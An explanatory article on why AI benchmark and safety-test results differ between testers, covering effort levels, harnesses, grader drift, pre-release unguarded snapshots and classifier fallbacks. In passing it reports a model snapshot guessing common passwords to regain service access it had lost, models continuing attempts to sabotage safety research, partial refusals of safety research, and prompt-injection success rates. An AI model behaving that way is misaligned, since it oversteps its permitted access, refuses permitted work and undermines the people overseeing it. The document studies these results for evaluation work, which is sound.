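Suppose one tester ran 200 coding tasks through Claude Code with default settings on 1 April, and another ran the same tasks through the API at high effort that day. Both could correctly report that they had tested Claude Opus 4.6, but the first would probably have found the model weaker. Some gap would have been normal even in the unaffected week, because the testers had different system prompts and tools. If the first tester had repeated the tasks on 12 April and got better results, a reader might have wrongly concluded that Anthropic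 had improved the model, even though the second tester's API results would have stayed about the same.

The caching bug would also have affected the testers differently. An automated benchmark rarely sits idle for an hour, so it would not have triggered the bug even when run through Claude Code. A study of professional developers would have included people who returned from a break of an hour or more to a session that kept losing its reasoning.

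A 3% drop is hard to detect. If a model solves 70% of tasks, two independent runs need about 3,700 tasks each to have an 80% chance of finding a three-point difference. With 200 tasks each, chance alone often produces a larger gap, so "no significant difference" in a test that small wouldn't show that the prompt line was harmless. The line's effect is also too small to explain a 15-point disagreement between two testers.

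Anthropic's tests also missed the problems at first. Many employees used a different build from the public one, and an unrelated change hid the caching bug in most sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first toward editing it straight away. Her findings fit the three causes, though Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every finding. InfoQ also mentions a user who reported that the length limits were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

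Anthropic explained the lower default in a dialog inside the product, so a careful tester could have recorded it. The other two changes seem to have been silent until the company published its account. Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to introduce riskier changes gradually.

### Reasoning effort

Effort can change a result far more than that prompt line did. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 at all five effort levels on GDPval-AA v2, a benchmark of professional work. The scores spanned 407 Elo points, and the model wrote about eight times as much output at the highest level as at the lowest. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 407-point lead is expected to win about 91% of comparisons. Two testers using the same model name, host and harness could therefore report very different capabilities if they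 ran the model at different effort levels.

Changing the effort level can also reverse the ranking of two models. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1505 at maximum effort on a second benchmark of office work.

| Claude Opus 5's effort | AA-Briefcase Elo | Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 1720 | 215 ahead |
| Xhigh | 1693 | 188 ahead |
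| High | 1606 | 101 ahead |
| Medium | 1470 | 35 behind |
| Low | 1223 | 282 behind |

Each task cost $17.79 on average at maximum effort and $10.41 at high effort. A tester with a limited budget has good reason to use a lower level, but if the report names only "Claude Opus 5", readers can't tell whether the model is better or worse than its rival. Writing "default effort" isn't enough either, because the default may differ between products and dates, as it did in Claude Code.

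Developers sometimes report scores from reasoning levels that customers cannot buy. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found five changed figures. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitBench had risen from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell, so nobody outside OpenAI could have reproduced it. Anyone who cites such a page should note the date they read it.

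### Tools and memory in the harness

On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, ARC Prize, the organization behind ARC-AGI-3, published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%. Scores on these puzzle games depend on how many actions the model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses behind the scores. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model decides which notes to keep from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it.

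| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores also come from different effort levels. The best result with the Standard harness was 62.7%, at max effort, and the best with the adapter was 99.9%, at high effort. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. Effort changed scores a lot with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the adapter, so a tester can't assume that the effect of effort in one harness will be the same in another.

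OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI gives no separate score for each setting.

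OpenAI argues that testers should use these settings because its own products do. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing developers because it tests all models under the same conditions. OpenAI has an interest in the higher scores, but its argument is sound for anyone who wants to know how the model will perform in a product with these features. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, without which readers easily confuse them. Many reports, including TNW's launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

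Tools can widen such gaps. In a third harness, PRO-LONG, Astra could run code and wrote its own maze solvers and search programs for the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. They also aren't directly comparable with the human players' results, because the humans had no code interpreter.

### The grader as a second model

Many testers use a language model to grade answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. The grader has its own snapshot, prompt, effort setting and host, and any of these can change between two tests. If a stricter grader replaces the old one, a score can fall even if the tested model gives the same answers.

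*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) measured how scores change when a newer version of a model does the grading. The researchers gave 348 machine-learning research proposals to pairs of older and newer models with the same grading instructions. Three pairs were open-weight models, which they fixed by hash so that neither model in a pair could change during the study. The fourth was two dated OpenAI snapshots, GPT-5.4 from March 2026 and GPT-5.5 from April. They also had graders score the same proposals twice, to separate the effect of a version change from ordinary randomness.

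They used Kendall's τ to compare two sets of scores. In its simplest form, τ is the number of pairs of proposals in the same order in both sets, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated rankings give about 0. The table gives the results for the larger pool of proposals.

| Grader replaced | Change in average score, in standard deviations | τ when one version grades twice | τ between old and new |
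|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 by 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.70 (old), 0.68 (new) | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 by 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly chance | 0.70 (old), 0.82 (new) | 0.51 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 by 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.34 (old), 0.76 (new) | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 by GPT-5.5 | 0.73 stricter | 0.82 (new) | 0.66 |

In each case, the two versions agreed less with each other than one version agreed with itself. Whether the newer version scored higher or lower was unpredictable, which undermines the common assumption that newer graders are stricter. Mistral's newer version gave 93% of the proposals the same score while still writing a specific justification for each. Rewording the instructions restored some of the variation in scores, so a grader's scores depend on its prompt as well as its weights.

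For the OpenAI pair, two snapshots only seven weeks apart, Zhang and Yang also counted how often the versions put a proposal on different sides of a pass mark of 6. This happened for 32.7% of proposals. If all those disagreements went in one direction, a pass rate could shift by almost 33 percentage points. Proposals differ from safety-test transcripts, and in a second experiment with code reviews the shifts differed in size and sometimes in direction. The results therefore don't predict how much a particular refusal rate would move, but they are a good reason to check.

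Checking a small sample first takes less work, but it can understate disagreement. On 48 selected proposals, the OpenAI versions disagreed on only 12.5%, far below the figure for the larger pool. In an early check, repeated runs of the same grader on the same prompt agreed closely (a weighted κ of 0.86 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but a grader can be consistent and still apply a different standard from its predecessor.

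If both testers saved the answers they collected, regrading them can show how much of the gap in scores comes from the grader. Suppose the first tester reports a 70% pass rate with GPT-5.4 as grader, and the second reports 58% with GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 passes 61% of the first tester's saved answers, the change of grader accounts for nine of the twelve points, leaving three for the tested system, the harness and chance. If the provider has withdrawn one of the graders, the testers can regrade both sets of answers with a third. An open-weight grader with a recorded hash is the best choice because others can use exactly the same weights later.

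### What to state, and what a rerun can align

Both reports need the following details. The last column assumes that the provider still offers the tested snapshot.

| Setting | What to state | Can a rerun align it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Full text for an API test; app, account type and date for a chat test | Yes for text the tester wrote; usually not for an app's old prompt |
| Product version | Exact version, such as Claude Code 2.1.101 | Partly: an old version may still install, but server settings may have changed |
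| Reasoning effort | Level by name, even if it was the default | Yes, if the provider still offers that level |
| Memory | Whether the harness keeps reasoning, and what it deletes or condenses | Yes, if the harness code is available |
| Tools | List of tools, their descriptions and any limits on their use | Yes for the tester's own tools; not fully for live web search |
| Grader | Snapshot, prompt, effort and pass mark | Yes, from saved answers |

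Testers should regrade saved answers first, because that requires no new answers from the tested model. Effort is the next easiest thing to match. If one report doesn't give the effort level, the other tester can run a sample of tasks at the lowest, middle and highest levels. A reported score well outside the range of those results needs another explanation. For example, no effort level brought GPT-6 Astra above 62.7% with the Standard harness, so an unlabeled score of 98% must have come from another setup.

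After that, the testers should exchange system prompts and harness code and change one of them at a time, since an old prompt in a new harness may behave differently from either original. They should also run one unchanged setup twice, as they would when comparing two hosts. A provider's hidden interventions, such as those in Claude Fable 5, may remain in place whatever prompt or effort level the testers choose.

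## Comparing pre-release tests of unguarded snapshots with later public tests

Developers do most of their safety testing before release, and they can switch off safeguards that stay in place for outsiders. They may also give early versions to invited testers such as AISI and METR. A score from this stage can come from a system that no customer ever uses, because the weights may be from an earlier point in training and refusals or classifiers may be missing. The testers may also have had little time. Such a score is therefore likely to differ from one measured through the public API, even if both tests were sound.

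### What a refusal hides

A test of a dangerous capability is meant to measure what the weights can do, and a refusal gives almost no information about that. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 virology questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 50. If refusals count as wrong answers, it scores 30%. If it had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 30% to 80%. Counting only the 50 questions it answered gives 60%, which is a fair estimate only if the refused questions were no harder than the others. Evaluators ask for a helpful-only model because it answers nearly all the questions, which removes most of this uncertainty.

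Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results for both kinds of model on the same test, which measures whether a model could run a social media influence campaign on its own. The model works in a simulation of several platforms, with tools for creating accounts, posting and tracking results. It must keep a campaign going for several weeks of simulated time while the platforms ban accounts and limit posting. One scenario calls for a campaign to discourage a candidate's voters, and the other for messages that inflame divisions between demographic groups. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at each of three difficulty levels and reported the median score at the highest level, out of a maximum of 32.

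In Anthropic's influence-campaign tests, the helpful-only version of Opus 5 scored 23.5 on the first scenario and 26.0 on the second, while the fully trained version refused both. An outside group repeating the test through the public API would probably report that Opus 5 doesn't run influence campaigns, which would be correct for the public product. Anthropic's scores are evidence about what someone could do with the weights after getting around the refusals. Even without refusals, Anthropic judges that a real campaign would need substantial human direction for many of its steps.

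The choice of statistic matters more if the model refuses only some of the time. Suppose an outside tester finds a wording that the released model accepts in three of eight runs, with scores of 22, 24 and 26, and counts the five refusals as zero. The median is 0, the mean is 9 and the maximum is 26. All three correctly summarize the runs, but only the maximum is close to the helpful-only result.

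"Helpful-only" doesn't always mean that a model never refuses. Anthropic says in the card's introduction that such a version has no safeguards, but in the section on influence campaigns it says the version's harmlessness training was "reduced". A version with reduced harmlessness training may still refuse a few requests or hold back in some answers, so it could score somewhat below what the weights can do.

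The word "safeguards" is also ambiguous in the card. Anthropic says in the introduction that tests used the final snapshot "and include safeguards" unless it specifies otherwise. In the cyber section, however, it says that it disabled production safety interventions for those tests "as elsewhere in this card". Both statements can be true if the default includes the refusals the model learned in training but not the classifiers and other systems around it. The descriptions of individual tests mostly support this reading, so the card contains results from at least three different conditions.

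| Condition | Test of Claude Opus 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version | Influence campaigns | Median scores of 23.5 and 26.0 out of 32 |
| Trained refusals, production safeguards off | Malicious requests in Claude Code | Refused 89% |
| Trained refusals, production safeguards off | Exploits for flaws in the Firefox 147 browser | 131 full exploits in 250 attempts |
| Trained refusals, product safeguards on | Hidden instructions in web pages, with thinking on | No successful attacks, compared with 3.7% of attempts with safeguards off |

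The Firefox figure is the easiest to misuse. An outside group testing the same weights through an ordinary account might report almost no exploits, because it would encounter classifiers designed to block this kind of work. Anthropic ran the web-page test in Claude Cowork, but the 3.7% describes a configuration that no Cowork user can have, because the product always has some protection against hidden instructions.

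### Earlier weights and less time

Invited testers often receive a checkpoint from before the end of training. Models usually become more capable as training continues, so an early checkpoint tends to score lower than the released model. But developers can also use training to reduce a skill. Anthropic experimented with this for Claude Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities. If testers had received a checkpoint from before a successful reduction, they would have measured more cyber skill than the public model had.

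Refusals and other habits can also change late in training. Safety training near the end may add refusals, but developers also train models to stop refusing harmless requests, so the refusal rate can rise or fall. Anthropic notes in the Opus 5 card that the final model is less condescending toward users than earlier snapshots were, though slightly more condescending than the older models it was compared with. A tester's complaint about the tone of a pre-release snapshot could therefore have been accurate but no longer apply to the released model.

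Anthropic's own findings also come from different stages of training. It studied Opus 5's internal workings largely on an early snapshot. The card also describes an intermediate snapshot that was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. A reader who quotes either finding should name the stage, because the card's default, the final snapshot, doesn't apply to them.

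Time is also short before a release. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers usually produce model reports on tight commercial schedules, which put in-house teams and outside evaluators under intense pressure and raise the risk of errors. Under their standard, developers should state how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. A short window mostly lowers scores on capability tests because testers have fewer chances to improve their prompts and tools, whereas public testers can keep trying for months.

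Less time for testing safeguards makes a model look safer. Attackers with a week to get past the refusals will probably find fewer ways than the public finds in three months. When Anthropic published the Opus 5 card, it was still setting up a public bug bounty for attacks on the model and planned to add the results later.

Sometimes the developer has the better tools. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets toward a working exploit for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Anthropic raised the time limit per attempt from 5 hours to 12 because the model might otherwise run out of time at high reasoning effort before using all its turns. In half of the attempts, the harness also told the model to keep trying if it stopped early, which raised the average from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 capabilities that the benchmark checks. Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits in the two sets of attempts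 combined. Someone who ran only the set without these prompts, with the original time limit, might find half as many or fewer even if the model were the same.

### The highest score among several snapshots

Anthropic ran its chemical and biological tests on several snapshots of Opus 5 and on a helpful-only version, and it reports the highest score on each test, as it did for some tests of Claude Opus 4.7. This makes sense for a developer deciding how much protection a model needs, because underestimating a danger is usually worse than overestimating it. But the highest of several scores is nearly always above a typical snapshot's score, even if all the snapshots are equally good.

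Suppose a developer gives five snapshots a test of 100 questions, and each snapshot has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. Each will score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The probability that any one snapshot scores above 55 is about 16%, but the probability that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. If the developer reports only the highest score, it will more often than not report a score above 55 for a model that would average 50 on repeated tests.

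The expected highest score among n snapshots is roughly μ + σ·d(n), where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation and d(n) increases with n.

| Snapshots tested | d(n) | Expected highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 52.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 55.8 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 59.3 |

In practice, chance alone often produces a smaller gap, because a model gets some questions right every time and others wrong every time. If only 20 of the 100 questions varied between runs, each with an even chance of a right answer, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 points, and the best of five snapshots would score about 2.6 points above the average. Averaging several runs of each snapshot before picking the highest would shrink the gap further.

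Snapshots also differ in ability, so some of the gap can be real. Suppose their true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, on top of the 5 points from chance. The best of five would then score about 56.8. Only about a quarter of its lead over the average would reflect ability, because ability accounts for 9 of the 34 units of variance (3² out of 3² + 5²). If the same snapshot were tested again, its expected score would be about 52. A later public result of 51 would be consistent with this, although it might look like a fall of six points.

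This matters most when a score is near a threshold. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on its two long virology tasks as notable, and Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872. If the 0.802 is the highest of several scores, as the card's description of the method implies, a typical snapshot may well have scored below 0.80. An outside group that measured 0.77 would then appear to contradict Anthropic about whether the model crossed the threshold. Anthropic applied its stronger protections to Opus 5 regardless, so its decision didn't depend on the 0.002 margin.

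The highest scores on several tests can also come from different snapshots, so that no single model achieved them all. If five equally good snapshots take three unrelated tests, the chance that one of them gets the top score on all three is 1 in 25, so the three published figures will usually come from at least two snapshots. McCaslin and colleagues' standard calls for representative statistics such as the mean and the maximum, along with the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. A reader could use the mean and the number of snapshots to do the calculation above with real figures.

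### OpenAI's o3, December 2024 to April 2025

The best-known gap between a preview and a released model involves OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that a preview scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an older and easier set of puzzles than ARC-AGI-3. A second configuration, using about 172 times as much computing, scored 87.5%. The released model scored much lower when ARC Prize tested it in April 2025, the month it went on sale. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the preview and the released model were different models.

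| | Preview, December 2024 | Released model, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7%; 87.5% with much more computing | 41% at low effort; 53% at medium effort |
| Training on ARC puzzles | On 75% of the public training set | None, according to OpenAI |
| Computing | 6 samples per puzzle; 1,024 in the larger configuration | Less at every effort level on sale than in the preview |
| Purpose | Demonstration before release | Tuned for chat and other products |

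Even the smallest gap, between 75.7% and 53%, is almost 23 points. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of it came from the model, its training on the puzzles or the amount of computing, because all three changed together. The released model was a different one, built for other uses and run with less computing per question, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI weakened o3 after the demonstration.

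A second dispute concerned FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI announced a score of about 25% in December, but Epoch AI got about 10% when it tested the released model in April. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger internal harness or more computing power. OpenAI's score also came from an earlier edition with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used one with 290.

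A rough calculation suggests that the larger problem set could explain only part of the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the later edition contained all 180 and the model failed every one of the 110 new problems, it would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. The remaining five or six points would have to come from the model, the computing, the harness or chance. The calculation fails if Epoch AI replaced some of the old problems, so it is only a guide to how large the effect could be.

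Testers can use the same benchmark name for different versions of a test. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI used a modified version of ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, in its report on o3. OpenAI replaced the multiple-choice answers with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. A weaker model could easily have scored higher on the original version.

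### How invited testers describe their access

AISI tested Claude Opus 5 twice before its release, and Anthropic reprints both of AISI's statements in full. The statement on misalignment is a good model for others because it describes the test setup. AISI says it used a pre-release checkpoint at a temperature of 1.0 and the second-highest reasoning effort, with access to the model's full reasoning and without external safety classifiers. A later tester can match the temperature and probably the effort, but the full reasoning is harder to get. Without it, nobody could properly repeat AISI's measure of how often the model's reasoning disagreed with its output (1.6% of cases for Opus 5).

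AISI also reran all its tests on the release checkpoints of the four older Claude models in the comparison. Its figures for those models therefore apply to the weights Anthropic released, while its figures for Opus 5 come from an earlier snapshot. Opus 5 partially refused to help with safety research in 11.1% of cases, compared with 9.4% for Claude Opus 4.8. That gap is small enough that a little late training could have reversed it. Late training is much less likely to have reversed the result of another test, in which AISI started the models partway through an attempt to sabotage safety research. Opus 5 actively continued in 2 of 1,482 samples (0.1%), compared with 13.6% for Claude Mythos 5.

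The statement on cyber capabilities has less detail. AISI says it had "early checkpoints", while Anthropic refers to one "earlier snapshot", so it's unclear whether all the results come from the same weights. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol leaves the same doubt about the two versions METR received. AISI reports a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt and says a larger budget would probably have improved performance. It doesn't mention the reasoning effort or whether classifiers were active.

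AISI and Anthropic seem to disagree about how Opus 5 compares with Mythos 5. AISI judged the two models similar at attacking small, weakly defended company networks, but Anthropic found Opus 5 well behind at developing exploits. On the Firefox test, Opus 5 produced a full exploit in 52.4% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 88.4%.

The early checkpoint probably doesn't explain the difference, because it would normally have made Opus 5 look weaker in AISI's tests, not stronger. The tasks explain more of it. AISI's simulated networks contain common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so a model can get through them without being able to turn a crash into a working exploit, as the Firefox test requires. Anthropic also ran CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage operations that is closer to AISI's tests. Opus 5 solved 33.7% of it and Mythos 5 solved 47.0%,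 so Anthropic's and AISI's results may still disagree somewhat.

Part of the discrepancy disappears in AISI's averages. On a network called "Doing Life", Opus 5's best attempt reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but on average it completed fewer steps than Mythos 5. On a second network, "Cooling Tower", Opus 5 had the higher average. The numbers of attempts are also small. Opus 5 solved a third network, "The Last Ones", in 8 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%.

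### Which way each condition moves a result

Readers can often work out which way a pre-release condition shifts test results, even if nobody can measure by how much. The table compares each condition with a later test of the released model through an ordinary account.

| Pre-release condition | Effect on a capability score | Effect on the refusal rate | When the direction is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
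| Helpful-only model | Usually higher | Much lower | For capability, if the training that removed refusals also damaged performance |
| Classifiers switched off | Higher on topics they block, otherwise about the same | Lower on those topics | If the developer doesn't say which topics the classifiers cover |
| Early checkpoint | Usually lower | Either | For capability, if later training deliberately reduced the skill |
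| Late safety training still to come | About the same or slightly higher | Usually lower | For refusals, if the late training also targeted unnecessary refusals |
| Short access period | Lower | Little effect on plain requests; higher for attempts to get around refusals | If the developer supplied better tools than the public has |
| Unfinished tools or harness | Usually lower | Little effect | If the developer's internal tools are better than the released ones |
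| Highest score over several snapshots | Higher | Depends on whether the developer picks the highest or lowest rate | The direction is known for capability, but the size depends on the number of snapshots |
| More computing than customers can buy | Usually higher | Unknown | Always, for refusals |
| Another edition of the test | Unknown | Unknown | Until someone runs both editions on one model |

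Pre-release and public tests usually differ in several ways at once, and the effects can cancel out. Testing an early checkpoint probably lowered AISI's capability scores for Opus 5, while missing classifiers, if they were missing, would have raised them. How much a classifier affects scores depends on the topic. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 where its safety classifiers don't trigger and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do.

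A finding may still hold when a known difference in test conditions works against it. Anthropic compared how well models resist instructions hidden in the material they read. It tested Claude models without additional safeguards but tested other developers' models through their public endpoints, some of which may have had such safeguards. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. Additional safeguards on OpenAI's endpoint would have made GPT-5.6 Sol look better, so this difference can't explain Opus 5's lead. Other features of the test could still explain it, and Anthropic ran the comparison itself.

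A public model that outscores the unguarded snapshot deserves more attention than one that scores lower. Suppose a developer reports that a helpful-only model solved 30% of a set of cyber tasks, and an outside group later gets 45% from the public model on the same tasks. Refusals and classifiers can't explain this gap, since they would have lowered the public score. The released weights may be more capable than the ones the developer tested, the outside group may have a better harness, or the graders may differ. In the first two cases, the developer underestimated the danger, so the outside group should send its results to the developer.

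Outsiders usually can't determine for themselves whether a pre-release score and a later public score conflict. Abraham and Bucknall set three conditions for linking a safety evaluation to the model on sale. The evaluation must name a unique identifier, outsiders must still be able to call that identifier through the API, and the method must be detailed enough to repeat. A checkpoint that the developer never released fails the second condition. The developer can supply the missing comparison by running the released version on the same test, with the same harness and grader, and publishing both results together. AISI did the equivalent for the four older Claude models. If a developer has published only the pre-release score, readers have reason to ask for the released version's score before treating a later public score as a contradiction.

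## Scoring a guarded product that refuses or switches models

Once a model is on sale, most outside testers have to test it with its safeguards on. If a classifier stops a request during a test, the testers can count the task as failed, let another model finish it, or leave it out of the score. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, this choice moved the score on one science test by almost 38 points.

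Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations with the same weights. Fable 5 was for general use and had new classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or frontier AI development, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5 and at first released it only to vetted partners that defend critical software.

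The names Fable 5 and Mythos 5 don't distinguish all the configurations. Anthropic's launch post also announced a program for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. The post calls this version Fable 5 with safeguards removed in one place and Mythos 5 in another. A biologist and a security company could therefore both report on "Mythos 5" after testing it with different safeguards. Some labels in the system card were also wrong at first. Two days after publication, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in the FrontierCode, CursorBench and AutomationBench sections, so anyone who saved the first edition may have the wrong configuration for those results.

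### What happens to a flagged request

The outcome depends on how the request reached Anthropic.

| Route | What happens to a flagged request | Where the tester can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Web, desktop and mobile apps | The latest Opus model answers, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch | A notice to the user |
| API with default settings | The API blocks the request and returns no answer | A refusal reason and category in the response |
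| API with server-side fallback switched on | A second model that the tester has designated answers | The response object |
| API with the tester's own retry code | The tester's software sends the request to another model | The tester's own logs |
| Some other Claude interfaces | The latest Opus model answers, and the user can't turn this off | A separate event in the session log |

Claude Code seems to belong in the last row. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, Claude Code switched automatically to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a log event instead of in the answer. A tester who saved only the answers could not have told which model wrote them.

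According to the system card, the API has no automatic fallback by default, so a tester should expect refusals to name Fable 5 as the model. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) got this result in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, when they sent eight sets of medical questions to Fable 5 through the API. All 1,945 refusals named the model as claude-fable-5. The paper presents this as a conflict with Anthropic's launch documentation, which describes a fallback to Opus 4.8, but it is consistent with the API default in the system card.

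Their logs also show that the classifiers can stop an answer after Fable 5 has begun writing it. Of the 305 refusals on one set of specialist exam questions, 266 contained no text, which suggests that a classifier stopped the request before the model began to answer. The other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning from Fable 5, so the newsletter article's statement that a flagged prompt never reached the model is wrong for those cases.

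### Strict, blended and untouched-only scores

Let a be the share of tasks that the guarded model completes without a refusal or a switch, p its accuracy on those tasks, and q the accuracy of the fallback on the rest. There are three ways to report the result:

- The strict score counts every refused or switched task as a failure: S = ap.
- The blended score includes the fallback's results: B = ap + (1 − a)q.
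- The untouched-only score leaves the affected tasks out: U = p.

The untouched-only and strict scores can be far apart. In Okonkwo and colleagues' results on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, Fable 5 refused 222 questions and answered 1,015 of the other 1,051 correctly. Its untouched-only score is 96.6%, but its strict score, counting refusals as wrong, is 79.7% (1,015 of 1,273).

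They didn't run a fallback, but their data put bounds on the blended score. All three comparison models, including Opus 4.8, correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed or refused. Fable 5 got only 36 questions wrong, so at least 179 of those 215 must be ones it refused. If Opus 4.8 did as well on a second try, it would have correctly answered at least 179 of the 222 refused questions, and the blended score would have been between 93.8% and 97.2%. Three careful reports on the same answers could give about 80%, 95% and 97%, depending on how they scored refusals.

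### GPQA Diamond: 56% or 93%

Vals AI, a benchmarking company, tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the API refused many questions, especially on biology and cybersecurity, so Vals AI had Opus 4.8 handle every task that Fable 5 refused, for a blended score of 93.18%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives the strict score as 55.56%, which moved the model from second place to 94th.

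Subtracting the strict score from the blended one gives the fallback's contribution, (1 − a)q = 37.62%. This isn't enough to determine both the share of refusals (1 − a) and Opus 4.8's accuracy on those questions (q), so a reader has to assume one of them. The table shows what different values of q imply.

| Assumed accuracy of Opus 4.8 on refused questions (q) | Share refused (1 − a) | Fable 5's accuracy on the rest (p) |
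|---|---|---|
| 85% | 44.3% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 41.8% | 95.5% |
| 93.18%, the same as Fable 5 | 40.4% | 93.2% |
| 95% | 39.6% | 92.0% |
| 100% | 37.6% | 89.1% |

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the share refused must be between 37.6% and 44.4%, and Fable 5's accuracy on the questions it answered must be at least 89.1%. The 55.56% therefore almost entirely reflects how often the classifiers intervened, and is not evidence that Fable 5 knows little science. The blended score overstates how many questions Fable 5 itself answered correctly, because Opus 4.8 supplied about 40% of the correct answers.

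The calculation assumes that the fallback model answers a refused question as well as it would have if the tester had asked it directly. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) tested this by running the same 120 prompts on Fable 5 alone, Opus 4.8 alone, and Fable 5 with server-side fallback. Combining Fable 5's own answers with Opus 4.8's answers to the refused questions gave a predicted score of 0.91. The fallback configuration scored 0.92, a difference of about one question. This is good evidence for the formula on single questions, though the sample is small.

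### Scores from a report that gives only the blended figure

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before launch, in cooperation with Anthropic, and published blended scores. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and scored 64.9, the highest of any model at the time.

Humanity's Last Exam, one of the tests in the index, is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Fable 5 scored 53% on it and fell back to Opus 4.8 on 9% of questions. The fallback can't have contributed more than 9 points, so the strict score must be between 44% and 53%. Opus 4.8 scored just under 46% on the whole test. If it did equally well on the refused questions, it contributed about 4 points, which leaves Fable 5 with a strict score of about 49%, still ahead of Opus 4.8. The same calculation doesn't work for the index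 score of 64.9, because the index also includes results that aren't pass rates, such as an Elo rating for office work.

When two models score close together, the fallback can determine which one leads. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on a later version of the index and Fable 5 with fallback scored 60. If Fable 5 still fell back on 8% of tasks, and the fallback was 15 points less accurate on them than Fable 5 would have been, the switch would have lowered its score by about 1.2 points. This is only a rough estimate, but it is larger than the one-point gap, so the order of the two models is uncertain.

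### Agents' Last Exam: figures that don't add up

Agents' Last Exam tests whether agents can complete long professional tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 partway through them. The testers reported results unaffected by the switch separately from composite results.

| | Untouched tasks | Switched tasks | Composite |
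|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 in Claude Code | 22.8% | 17.6% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 23.8% | not given | 24.0% |
| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 15.8% | not given | not given |

The 22.0% composite doesn't follow from the other figures. With 35% of tasks switched, it should be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or 21.0%. The composite would be 22.0% if only about 15% of tasks had been switched.

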